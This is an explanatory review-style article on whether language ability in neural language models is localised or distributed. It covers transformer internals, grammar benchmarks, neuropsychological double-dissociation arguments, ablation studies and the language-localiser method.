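# Is language competence in neural networks localised or distributed across units and layers?

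## Language competence, units and layers in a transformer

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Such models can write grammatical sentences, but researchers disagree about where in the network that ability sits. Some think it depends on a small set of parts that an experimenter can find, count and switch off, while others think it comes from activity spread through the whole network. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models of up to 123 billion parameters, which anyone can download and inspect. The findings may not hold in closed commercial models.

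Nearly all of these models are transformers, and "unit" and "layer" mean little until one has seen how a transformer works.

### From "The keys on the cabinet" to "are"

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) gives the unfinished sentence "The keys on the cabinet" as an example of a grammar task for models. The next word should be "are", because the subject is "keys". But the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet", so a model that used only the last word or two would tend towards "is".

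The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose there are five here, one per word. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 numbers (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Each of the five positions then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer changes that vector only by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it.

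A layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. At the position of "cabinet", each head computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one, takes the weighted sum of the vectors there, transforms it with a matrix and adds the result to the stream at "cabinet". The second block, the MLP or feed-forward block, works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the length of the stream. In a simplified form of the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, and leaving out a rescaling step before each block:

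x′ = x + (sum of the head outputs)

x″ = x′ + g(x′W₁)W₂

Here x is the stream at one position as it enters the layer, x″ is the stream as it leaves, W₁ and W₂ are the two matrices, and g is the nonlinear function. The outputs of g are the MLP neurons.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "cabinet" by one more matrix. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary (about 128,000 of them in Llama 3), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If "are" is more probable than "is", the model got the agreement right.

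An MLP block has no access to other positions, so only attention can carry the information that the subject is plural from "keys" to "cabinet". Researchers have traced this route in small models. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2B on sentences where a relative clause separates subject and verb. They ran the model on pairs of sentences that differed in the subject's number, copied the activity of one component at a time from one run into the other, and measured how much the verb prediction changed. One attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect. It added a signal for the subject's number to the stream at the last position, and one MLP neuron in the same layer responded to that signal. Positive values of the neuron pushed the output towards "are" and "were", and negative values pushed it towards "is" and "was".

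Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, report a similar result for Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter model, using sentences almost identical to the one above. By the end of training, 18 MLP neurons and a single attention head are enough to capture the main channel for agreement. This is among the most localised results in the literature, but it concerns one rule of English in one small model. Ferrando and Costa-jussà likewise warn that their results in Gemma models may not carry over to other model families.

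### What counts as a unit

Studies of localisation usually report a number or percentage of "units", but they do not all count the same thing. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) record the residual stream as it leaves each layer. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, which gives 131,072 units. The model's MLP neurons are a separate and larger set. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for these and call a number in any other representation a "unit" or "dimension", a sensible convention that the field has not adopted.

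| Kind of unit | What it is | How many in Llama 3 8B | 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream coordinate | One entry of the running vector, recorded after a layer | 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 | about 1,311 |
| MLP neuron | One number after the nonlinear function | 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 | about 4,588 |
| Attention head | The whole vector that one head adds to the stream | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | about 10 |

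Pythia-1b has 16 layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, or 131,072 in total. Yao and colleagues picked their 18 neurons from this population. AlKhamissi and colleagues would pick units in Llama 3 8B from a population of the same size, but the two populations are unrelated.

A residual coordinate is a running total across layers, whereas an MLP neuron belongs to one layer, which computes its value afresh. Coordinate 17 after layer 10 is coordinate 17 after layer 9 plus whatever layer 10 added. Elhage and colleagues point out that information, once added, stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The 131,072 coordinates are therefore 4,096 totals read at 32 depths, and readings at neighbouring depths will tend to resemble each other.

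A single coordinate of the residual stream may not mean anything on its own. Elhage and colleagues note that if one rotated the residual stream, mixing all its coordinates together, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so the design favours no particular set of axes. MLP neurons lack this symmetry because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Ferrando and colleagues therefore consider them more likely to have individual meanings, but whether a particular neuron does must be checked by experiment.

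An attention head outputs a vector, and Elhage and colleagues say a head usually operates in a subspace of 64 or 128 dimensions. Switching off one head removes far more than switching off one neuron, so "one head" and "one neuron" are not comparable measures of how concentrated an ability is. All three kinds of unit take a new value at every token, so when researchers report that a unit "responds" to a sentence, they have usually picked one position or averaged over several.

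### Formal and functional competence

In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) divide language competence into formal and functional competence. Formal linguistic competence means getting the form of the language right: which strings of sounds could be words, how word parts combine, which words fit which slots, and how words make up a sentence. Someone who says "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep" shows formal competence. Functional linguistic competence means using language to do things in the world, and it draws on abilities that are not specific to language. Telling a teenager "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" requires knowing the age rule and the listener's age, and inferring that the rule applies.

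The sentence "Paris is the capital of Italy" is well formed but factually wrong. Knowing that it is wrong takes world knowledge, which is part of functional competence, along with reasoning, social inference and keeping track of a situation as a story unfolds. Word meaning belongs to formal competence to the extent that it governs how words are used, while general knowledge about the things words refer to is functional. Logic and mathematics also count as functional competence, even though they are called "formal reasoning" in this scheme.

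Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had come close to human-level formal competence in English but remained patchy in functional tasks. The judgement about functional tasks is now dated, since Hanna and colleagues noted only a year later that additional training had markedly improved models' reasoning. Mahowald and colleagues also conjectured that a model that uses language as people do would need both competences, and that this might require mechanisms specialised for formal competence and distinct from the rest. This conjecture matters for localisation because it concerns a model's internal organisation, so a high test score can't settle it.

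### Scoring grammar with minimal pairs

To test whether damaging some units harms a model's formal competence, experimenters usually score that competence with minimal pairs. Each pair consists of two sentences that differ in one relevant feature, and only one of them is acceptable. The experimenter compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences, without giving it instructions or asking it questions.

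The largest collection in common use is BLiMP, from Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP: The Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs for English*. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, called "paradigms", which are grouped into 12 "phenomena" such as subject-verb agreement. One pair is "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". Another pair, which tests words like "ever" that need a negative or similar context, is "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over". The model scores a point when it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, calculated as the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, each given the ones before it.

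Guessing gives 50%, but a more suitable baseline is the 61.2% scored by a simple statistical model that works from sequences of five words. GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, scored 81.5%. Individual human raters matched the intended answer 88.6% of the time, and the majority vote of 20 raters matched it for 96.4% of pairs. A score in the low nineties is therefore higher than a typical person would get alone.

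Warstadt and colleagues generated all the sentences in BLiMP from templates, which gives tight control but produces some odd English. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the sentences for low structural diversity and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had anticipated the second complaint. They argued that if a sentence about running around some glaciers is implausible, its ungrammatical partner is equally so, and the difference in probability still reflects the grammar. This seems right, but it doesn't address the lack of variety, which limits how far a BLiMP score generalises to ordinary text.

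SyntaxGym, the other standard test, is an online platform that Gauthier, Hu and colleagues (2020) built for targeted tests of this kind. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) describes 34 test suites for English, while AlKhamissi and colleagues count 30 subtasks in their experiments. SyntaxGym's score depends on the surprisal of a critical region of the sentence, often one word. A word's surprisal is −log₂ of its probability in context, so halving the probability adds one bit.

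Most suites also require several comparisons to hold at once. In an agreement item, "is" must be less surprising than "are" after "The author next to the senators", and "are" must be less surprising than "is" after "The authors next to the senator". Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, and chance over the whole collection is about 25%.

The stricter rule detects a fixed preference for one verb form, which a single comparison can miss. Yao and colleagues, who use a similar two-way rule, found that very early in training their Pythia models preferred the singular verb whatever the subject was, and all of them scored below 2%. A one-way test with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects would have given the same models about 50%, which looks like random guessing.

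The drawback is that a typical suite has only 20 to 30 items, so one item is worth three to five percentage points and small effects are hard to distinguish from noise. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) makes this criticism. It adds that some suites on questions and relative clauses score a word at which the sentence could still continue grammatically, so a model that reads from left to right has made no mistake there.

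### The language network in the human brain

Both the conjecture about separate mechanisms and the standard method for testing it come from neuroscience. Neuroscientists have used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity, to identify a set of connected areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, typically on the left, that they call the language network.

Neuroscientists identify the brain's language network by comparing a participant's responses to well-formed sentences and to lists of pronounceable non-words. Both are strings of letters on a screen, so the comparison cancels out much of the response to seeing and reading. The network consists of the areas that respond more to the sentences, so it is defined by function rather than anatomy. Scrambled real words, and sentences with nonsense in place of the content words, produce responses between those to sentences and those to non-words.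 According to Mahowald and colleagues, the same areas do not respond reliably when people do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code, listen to music or think about someone else's state of mind.

A second line of evidence comes from people with global aphasia, a condition caused by brain damage, usually from a stroke. They lose nearly all ability to produce or understand language apart from a small set of words, but some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations. This suggests that these abilities don't depend on the brain's language system.

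According to the standard account, as Hanna and colleagues summarise it, the brain's language network responds in the same way to syntax and word meaning, responds to both speech and writing and across languages, and is separate from areas with other functions. A model with a true counterpart would need a single population of units that supports all of formal competence and nothing else, not just a few units that respond preferentially to sentences.

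Hanna and colleagues report two objections to the account. Murphy and Woolnough object that it relies too heavily on selective responses in fMRI, and Forkel and Hagoort question whether formal and functional language use can be separated at all. The aphasia cases answer part of the first objection, since they show what people can do without language rather than which brain areas are active. They are much weaker evidence on whether syntax and word meaning share one undivided network, because stroke damage would not follow a boundary between the two. Hanna and colleagues take no position on whether the account is true of the brain and treat it as a hypothesis about models.

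The hypothesis is easier to test in a model than in a brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues could run the same contrast between sentences and non-words on a model. Neurologists depend on injuries that happen by chance, or on magnetic stimulation, which affects a coarse patch of tissue. Anyone with a model's parameters can use ablation, which means overwriting the activity of chosen units, for instance with zeros, and measuring what the model can no longer do.

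## What localised, distributed and modular mean

The claim that language is "localised" in a model can mean any of five things, and each needs its own test. Comparing sentences with non-words tests only selectivity.

| Claim | What it states | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Some units respond more strongly to language than to a matched control | Compare each unit's activity on sentences and on lists of non-words |
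| Necessity | Removing those units impairs language | Ablate them, score minimal pairs, and compare with ablating equally many random units |
| Separation | Removing them spares other abilities | Score arithmetic, reasoning or factual recall after the same ablation |
| Unity | The same units serve all of language | Select units separately for agreement and for word meaning, say, and measure the overlap |
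| Position | The units sit close together in depth | Compare the share of selected units in each layer with an even spread |

Any of these claims can be true while the one in the next row is false. For example, a unit can show selectivity without necessity if it responds to every sentence but no later layer uses its value.

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) uses findings in rats to show that a brain region can be indispensable for one ability without being reserved for it. The psychologist Karl Lashley reported in 1930 that rats lost a learned habit of telling bright from dark after damage to one visual area of the cortex, but not after damage to any other part. Destroying that area also abolished their memory of a maze, but so did destroying any other area of the same size.

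Separation doesn't imply unity. If one group of units handled agreement and another handled word meaning, ablating both would remove language and leave arithmetic intact, but no unit would serve both parts of language. Unity doesn't imply position either. One percent of Llama 3 8B's residual-stream coordinates, about 1,311, could all contribute to every part of formal competence and still be spread evenly across the layers, about 41 in each.

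### Local and distributed representation

In its technical sense, "distributed" is the opposite of "local", though it is often used as the opposite of "localised". Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a representation local when the network uses one computing element for each thing it represents. They grant that this is easy to understand because the structure of the network matches the structure of the knowledge. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit is part of many patterns. A representation like this could occupy just 50 neurons in one layer, which would make it both distributed and localised.

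A toy example illustrates how the usual tests work. In it, four MLP neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural, and the network adds up their values. It produces "are" if the sum is positive, "is" if the sum is negative, and picks one at random if the sum is zero. In the local version, neuron 1 is +1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, while the other three are always 0. In the distributed version, all four neurons are +0.25 after a plural subject and −0.25 after a singular one. Both versions give the same sums, so the two networks behave identically when undamaged.

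| | Local version | Spread version |
|---|---|---|
| Activity after plural minus activity after singular, neurons 1 to 4 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Size of the sum with neuron 1 set to zero | 0 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy with neuron 1 set to zero | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy with neuron 2 set to zero | 100% | 100% |

A selectivity test finds that one of the four neurons is selective in the local version and all four are in the spread version. If the experimenter had decided beforehand to keep the most selective quarter, she would get one neuron from each network, and the choice in the spread version would be arbitrary. Selecting a fixed percentage of units therefore can't show how concentrated the code is.

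Ablating one neuron at a time leads to the correct conclusion about the local version. The spread version relies entirely on its four neurons together, but accuracy stays at 100% after each single ablation. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that none of the neurons matters. Measuring the sum would reveal the mistake, because it falls by a quarter each time. This is a good reason to record how much a model's probabilities change as well as its accuracy.

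Noise makes the decline more gradual. If each working neuron has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, both intact networks score about 97.7%. Losing neuron 1 still reduces the local version to guessing, while the spread version drops to 95.8% with one neuron gone, 92.1% with two and 84.1% with three. Real networks can be just as tolerant of damage. *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes a 1986 network by Hinton and Sejnowski that linked 20 three-letter words to their meanings through 20 intermediate units. Removing a single intermediate unit made only 1.4% of its responses wrong.

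The spread version meets only half of the definition of a distributed representation, because its neurons carry nothing but number. Let them carry tense as well: for the past tense, neurons 1 and 2 go up by 0.25 and neurons 3 and 4 go down by 0.25, and for the present tense the changes are reversed. The sum of all four still gives the number, and neurons 1 and 2 minus neurons 3 and 4 gives the tense. Every neuron is now selective for number, and ablating all four destroys agreement, but it destroys tense too. Selectivity and necessity hold here while separation fails. (A network can even represent more properties than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.)

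### Modules and the argument from brain damage

In the loose sense, a module is a part that makes its own somewhat independent contribution to the whole, as in modular furniture. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used a stricter definition in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). According to Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, a Fodorian module is innate, hard-wired and informationally encapsulated, meaning it can't draw on what the rest of the mind knows. Optical illusions are the usual example, since two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Davies adds that Fodor's properties tend to occur together and can apply to a greater or lesser degree. The psychologist Max Coltheart's definition of a module includes none of these three properties, and Bullinaria suggests avoiding the word to reduce confusion.

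Fodor's strict sense of "module" fits transformers badly. A model starts training with no language module, and every block reads from the same residual stream, so the model would have to learn any encapsulation. The disputed claims about language models mostly concern modules in the loose sense, and separation is the part of that sense that ablation can test.

For the human mind, much of the evidence comes from double dissociations, in which damage to A impairs task 1 and spares task 2, while damage to B does the reverse. The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term in 1955, thought one half of the pattern was too weak by itself, because task 1 might be easier to impair than task 2.

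Davies gives an example from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits, but he learned new material normally. Psychologists in the 1960s mostly believed that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. KF's case was hard to reconcile with this view, and they moved towards models with a separate route into long-term memory.

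Even a pair of opposite deficits can come from damage to a single system. Suppose that performance on task 1 holds up under mild damage and then drops sharply, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. A mildly injured patient may then do better on task 1 than on task 2, and a severely injured patient may show the reverse. The psychologist Tim Shallice called such patterns resource artefacts. To rule them out, he required that patient A do better than patient B on one task and worse on the other.

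Inferring separate modules from a double dissociation requires two assumptions. The first is that only separate modules would produce a double dissociation. The second is that the undamaged parts keep working as they did before the damage, which Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, calls the locality assumption. Farah objects that the parts of the brain interact, so damage in one place changes what happens elsewhere.

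Her worry applies directly to transformers. Ablating units after layer 10 of a 32-layer model changes the input to the 22 layers above, so a fault in the output may arise in a layer the experimenter never touched. The weights in those layers stay the same, so locality holds for how each layer would respond to a given input, but not for its actual output. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a commentary on Farah, points out that rejecting locality doesn't commit anyone to distributed representation. Units that each stand for one word can still influence one another.

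### A double dissociation without modules

Researchers who built networks and then damaged them challenged the other premise. In 1991 Hinton and Shallice trained a small network to turn the letters of 40 words into features of their meanings. They wanted to imitate deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient may read RIVER as "ocean". Damage to different parts of the network produced the same mixture of errors seen in patients, with some wrong answers close in meaning and others close in spelling. The kind of error therefore revealed little about where the damage was.

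Plaut and Shallice extended this work to concrete and abstract words. They chose 20 pairs of words that differ by one letter, such as ROPE and ROLE, and described the meanings with 98 features. Concrete words had 18.2 features on average and abstract words had 4.7, on the theory that people can say more about a rope than about a role.

In the network's direct pathway, 32 letter units feed 10 intermediate units, which feed 98 semantic units, one for each feature. (The units of these older networks are closest to MLP neurons.) The semantic units also exchange signals with 10 "clean-up" units, and over several cycles this loop pulls a roughly correct pattern of features towards the exact meaning of a word. A second network then converts the meaning into a pronunciation. After training, both networks together pronounced all 40 words correctly.

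Plaut and Shallice removed between 5% and 70% of the connections in one place at a time and repeated each lesion 50 times with a different random choice of connections. The table shows two of their results beside the scores Bullinaria reports for two real patients, PW and CAV.

| Reader | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Patient PW | 67% | 13% |
| Network without 20% of its letter-to-intermediate connections | 52.7% | 25.4% |
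| Patient CAV | 36% | 55% |
| Network without 70% of its semantic-to-clean-up connections | 28.4% | 42.7% |

The average scores of the two damaged networks meet Shallice's test. The network with damage to the direct pathway does better on concrete words and worse on abstract words than the network with damage to the loop, so different amounts of damage to a single resource can't explain the pattern. However, the reversal occurs only with a severe lesion. With 20% of the semantic-to-clean-up connections removed, the scores were almost equal, at 78.9% and 78.8%.

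The number of semantic features explains this result. A concrete word activates many semantic units, which drive the clean-up units strongly, so the loop can repair much of the damage to the direct pathway. An abstract word activates few semantic units, so the loop contributes little. Damage to the direct pathway therefore impairs abstract words more, but the network can often process them without the loop. Consistent with this account, the clean-up units settled near 0 or 1 for concrete words and stayed around 0.5 for abstract ones. Plaut and Shallice also expected that, before the clean-up, the patterns for abstract words would be closer to their final meanings than those for concrete words, but they found the opposite.

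Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, analysed the result in detail. The network has no separate parts for concrete and abstract words. All 40 words depend on both the direct pathway and the loop, but to different degrees. Plaut also found that individual random lesions of equal size to the same pathway could produce either deficit, which makes a single patient an unreliable basis for a theory.

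This refutes the premise that only separate modules can produce a double dissociation. It does not challenge the locality assumption, a distinction Plaut had already made in the title of a 1994 reply to Farah, *Parallel distributed-processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption*.

The scores also show why "spares" must be taken literally in the test for separation. Removing 20% of the letter-to-intermediate connections cut the score for abstract words from 100% to 25.4% and the score for concrete words to 52.7%. Neither lesion spared either kind of word, but an experimenter who checked only which category's score fell further would have reported two separate systems. The patients' scores have the same weakness, since neither PW nor CAV read either kind of word normally.

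### How defenders of the inference reply

Bullinaria's reply to Plaut is partly about terminology. The direct pathway and the clean-up loop do different jobs, so damage to each should produce opposite deficits, and he thinks the only disagreement is over whether to call them modules. This is fair up to a point, but the patients had led some researchers to propose one module for concrete words and another for abstract words, and the network has neither.

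Bullinaria also argues that in a very small network, one unit may contribute so much that it acts as a module by itself, and removing it can produce dissociations in any direction. He therefore divides each contribution to an output by the total. In the toy case, this ratio is 1 for neuron 1 in the local version and 0.25 for every neuron in the spread version. When all the ratios are far below 1, no single loss can change an answer. In one of his simulations, a network with 30 hidden units had many contributions larger than the total, which was possible because others were negative and cancelled them. A network with 100 hidden units had very few on the same task.

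Bullinaria and Nick Chater had concluded that these accidental double dissociations disappear in larger networks, leaving only single ones. Plaut and Shallice's result probably isn't an accident of this kind, because they averaged over 50 random lesions and independently explained why the two places differ. Bullinaria's own chapter also weakens the general claim, since he found that damage throughout a fully distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones.

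Juola and Plunkett attribute some double dissociations to chance. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), they lesion a network with a single route and find apparent double dissociations in the tails of a bell curve. Damaging a network often enough and selecting the extreme results will produce opposite deficits. Researchers can easily check for this in a language model by running many random ablations of the same size and seeing whether the effect of ablating the chosen units falls outside the range of the random results.

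McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, produce a double dissociation in one network that learns past tenses. When they removed 80% of the connections before training, the network reached 75% on regular verbs and 22% on exceptions. When they hid the regular ending in 60% of the training examples where it should have appeared, the network reached 38% on regular verbs and 97% on exceptions. Both impairments were present during learning, so the result is weaker evidence about the effects of ablating a model that has finished training.

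Davies defends a weaker form of the inference from a double dissociation to separate modules. No pattern of data in any science entails a theory, and he sees no reason to hold neuropsychology to a stricter standard. Separate modules are one possible explanation of a double dissociation, to be weighed against others by how probable they are and how much they explain. Plaut's network provides another possible explanation. Chater is sceptical of the inference but reaches nearly the same practical conclusion, that a dissociation can count against particular models but each case has to be judged on its merits.

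Davies seems right that the strength of a double dissociation as evidence for separate systems depends on how well that explanation compares with its rivals. The rivals must therefore be examined, and in a trained network they always include the possibility that both abilities depend unevenly on one shared system. An experimenter with access to the weights can examine them by varying the size of the ablation, scoring both abilities each time, and looking at what the surviving units do.

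### Lesions in language models

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, extended this approach to transformers. They took five models of about one billion parameters and set some or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. They gave the damaged models 20 prompts from a test based on aphasia assessments, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the symptoms in the responses.

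Damage to the MLP blocks produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses, and damage to the attention blocks did so in 56.8%. The mix of symptoms differed more clearly, with MLP damage leading more often to vague or off-topic text and attention damage doing relatively more harm to fluency and word forms. This is good evidence that the two kinds of block contribute differently, but given Plaut's work, it is weak evidence for modules, because the symptoms differed only in proportion.

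Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms after damaging a single layer of a model with seven billion parameters. Symptoms returned when they damaged several layers at once. The spread version of the toy network behaves the same way, so a lack of symptoms after damage to one layer is poor evidence that the layer does nothing.

The same ambiguity arises in research on factual knowledge. An August 2026 preprint survey splits the question "Is knowledge localised?" into three. Representational localisation means that the knowledge can be read from a small set of units. Causal localisation means that intervening on a small set changes the behaviour that expresses the knowledge. Editable localisation means that updating a small region of the weights can change the knowledge. The survey warns against treating evidence for one kind as evidence for another.

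Representational localisation is close to selectivity, but a classifier can sometimes recover information from units that individually show no strong preference. Causal localisation covers necessity and part of separation, since the intervention should not damage the model generally. Editability has no counterpart among the five claims, which concern removing units rather than rewriting weights. The survey's list omits unity and position. Unity matters less for a single fact, such as the capital of France, than for language, which has many parts that might not share units.

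The survey also says that a claim of localisation must state how many units it involves, what kind they are, and how the researcher counted them. In the spread version of the toy network, a researcher can read the subject's number from one neuron but cannot change any of the network's answers by altering only one.

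## Selectivity: which units respond to language

### Two number units in an LSTM

Before transformers became standard, most neural language models were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry a memory from each word to the next. The best-known kind is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) searched an LSTM trained on Wikipedia text for the units that carry a subject's number forward to the verb. The model had two hidden layers of 650 units each, few enough that the researchers could ablate every unit separately, by fixing it at zero, and score subject-verb agreement again each time.

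Most of the test sentences come from templates. The easy ones, such as "the boy greets the guy", have no other noun between the subject and the verb, while the hard ones have a noun there that differs from the subject in number, as in "the boys near the car greet the guy". Scoring is the same as for minimal pairs, so guessing gives 50%.

Ablating unit 776 or unit 988, both in the second layer, reduced accuracy on hard sentences to around chance, and no other unit did so consistently. Unit 776 mattered only after plural subjects and unit 988 only after singular ones.

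| Sentences | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject, singular noun between | 92.0% | 48.0% | fell by less than 10% |
| Singular subject, plural noun between | 87.2% | fell by less than 10% | 54.2% |
| Plural subject, singular noun and adverb between | 99.2% | 63.7% | fell by less than 10% |
| Singular subject, plural noun and adverb between | 91.2% | fell by less than 10% | 54.0% |
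| Mixed sentences from real text | 93.9% | 75.3% | fell by less than 10% |

In the sentences from real text, unit 988 would have looked unimportant. It took controlled sentences to expose it.

An LSTM unit holds a memory value, and at each word it updates that value as follows:

new memory = f × (old memory) + i × (candidate value)

The network computes the candidate and the two gates, f and i, from the current word and its own previous state. Each gate lies between 0 and 1. If f is 1 and i is 0, the unit keeps its old value. Both number units come close to this setting between subject and verb, so "car" doesn't overwrite the number of "boys". Lakretz and colleagues traced the setting to a third unit, 1150, whose activity stays positive from the subject to its verb and then drops. Its unusually strong connections to the gates of both number units push f towards 1 and i towards 0. Unit 1150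 behaved the same way when a relative clause with its own verb separated the subject from the main verb, so the circuit follows sentence structure to some extent.

Ablating any single unit hardly reduced accuracy on the easy sentences, which suggested that the rest of the network also encoded grammatical number. To check, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recover the subject's number from all the other units when the subject appeared, then applied it to later words. It worked for several words but became reliably wrong at the second noun, because those units had switched to encoding the number of the latest noun.

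Ten of these short-range units, all in the second layer, connected to singular and plural verb forms in opposite directions. Each was selective, since a classifier could recover the current noun's number from that unit alone, but removing any one of them had little effect. Removing all ten hurt performance on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten. The network therefore had both a local and a distributed code for a single rule of grammar, and ablating units one by one revealed only the local code.

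### The language localiser, step by step

Ablating units one at a time becomes expensive in a model like Llama 3 8B, with its 131,072 residual-stream coordinates. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units by their responses instead, with the contrast that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network:

1. They gave the model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and cut each input to at most 12 tokens.
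2. They recorded every residual-stream coordinate at the output of every layer, at the last token of the input.
3. For each coordinate, they compared the size of its activity on the sentences with its size on the non-words, using a statistic called Welch's t.
4. They ranked all the coordinates in the model together and kept the 1% with the highest t.

They did this in 18 open-weight models from seven families, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The formula for Welch's t is:

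t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are a coordinate's mean activity on sentences and on non-words, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of inputs, both 240. The denominator estimates how much the difference in means would vary by chance. Two invented coordinates show what produces a high score.

| | Coordinate A | Coordinate B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean on sentences | 11.0 | 0.7 |
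| Mean on non-words | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation, both conditions | 8.0 | 0.2 |
| Denominator | √(64/240 + 64/240) = 0.730 | √(0.04/240 + 0.04/240) = 0.0183 |
| t | 2.74 | 10.95 |

Coordinate B's difference is a tenth of A's, but its t-value is four times as large, so B would rank far higher. The t-value measures how reliably a coordinate distinguishes sentences from non-words, not the absolute size of the difference. Setting A to zero would remove an average value of about 10 from the stream, compared with about 0.6 for B. If later layers weighted the two equally, setting A to zero would change the output more.

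The ranking also ignores the sign of activations. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), which reuses the procedure, states that it compares absolute values. A coordinate that averaged +3 on sentences and −3 on non-words would separate them very well, but its t would be close to zero. This is a limitation because the agreement neuron that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in Gemma 2B distinguishes plural from singular verbs by its sign.

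Step 4 returns 1% of the coordinates from any network, including one with no language ability. The 1% cutoff is also not a natural boundary, because some of the remaining coordinates may be significantly selective too, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge. Whether the selected coordinates should be called a "language network" depends on how they respond to new inputs.

### Responses to new inputs

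AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the selected coordinates on four kinds of text from the brain research, none of it used for the selection.

| Input | Real content words? | Sentence structure? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Yes | Yes |
| Scrambled sentences (word lists) | Yes | No |
| Jabberwocky sentences, with non-words such as "pront" and "blay" as content words | No | Yes |
| Scrambled Jabberwocky (non-word lists) | No | No |

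Averaged over ten models, the selected coordinates responded most to sentences, less to word lists and Jabberwocky, and least to non-word lists, a pattern similar to that of the brain's language network. They also responded less to arithmetic equations, C++ code and random characters than to natural language when the number of tokens was held equal. Randomly chosen coordinates had a different response profile.

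The coordinates were selected because they showed the largest difference between sentences and non-word lists, so that difference is the least informative result and shows only that the selection was reliable. The results for word lists, Jabberwocky, arithmetic and code are more informative because the selection did not guarantee them. Arithmetic and code matter most for the claim of selectivity because both are orderly and common in training data, so the coordinates do more than separate familiar text from gibberish.

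### The match to brain recordings

As a second check, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested whether the selected coordinates predict activity in the human language network. They gave the models sentences that people had read in an fMRI scanner, fitted a linear regression from the coordinates to the brain responses, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out sentences. They used two datasets: Pereira2018, in which 15 people read short passages, and Tuckute2024, in which five people read 1,000 unrelated six-word sentences.

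They repeated this with sets of different sizes and compared each with random sets of the same size. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance produces, gave these p-values:

| Share of coordinates | Number in Llama 3 8B | p, Pereira2018 | p, Tuckute2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125% | 41 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0.0625% | 82 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| 0.125% | 164 | 0.138 | 0.000 |
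| 0.25% | 328 | 0.548 | 0.013 |
| 0.5% | 655 | 0.195 | 0.169 |
| 1% | 1,311 | 0.084 | 0.458 |

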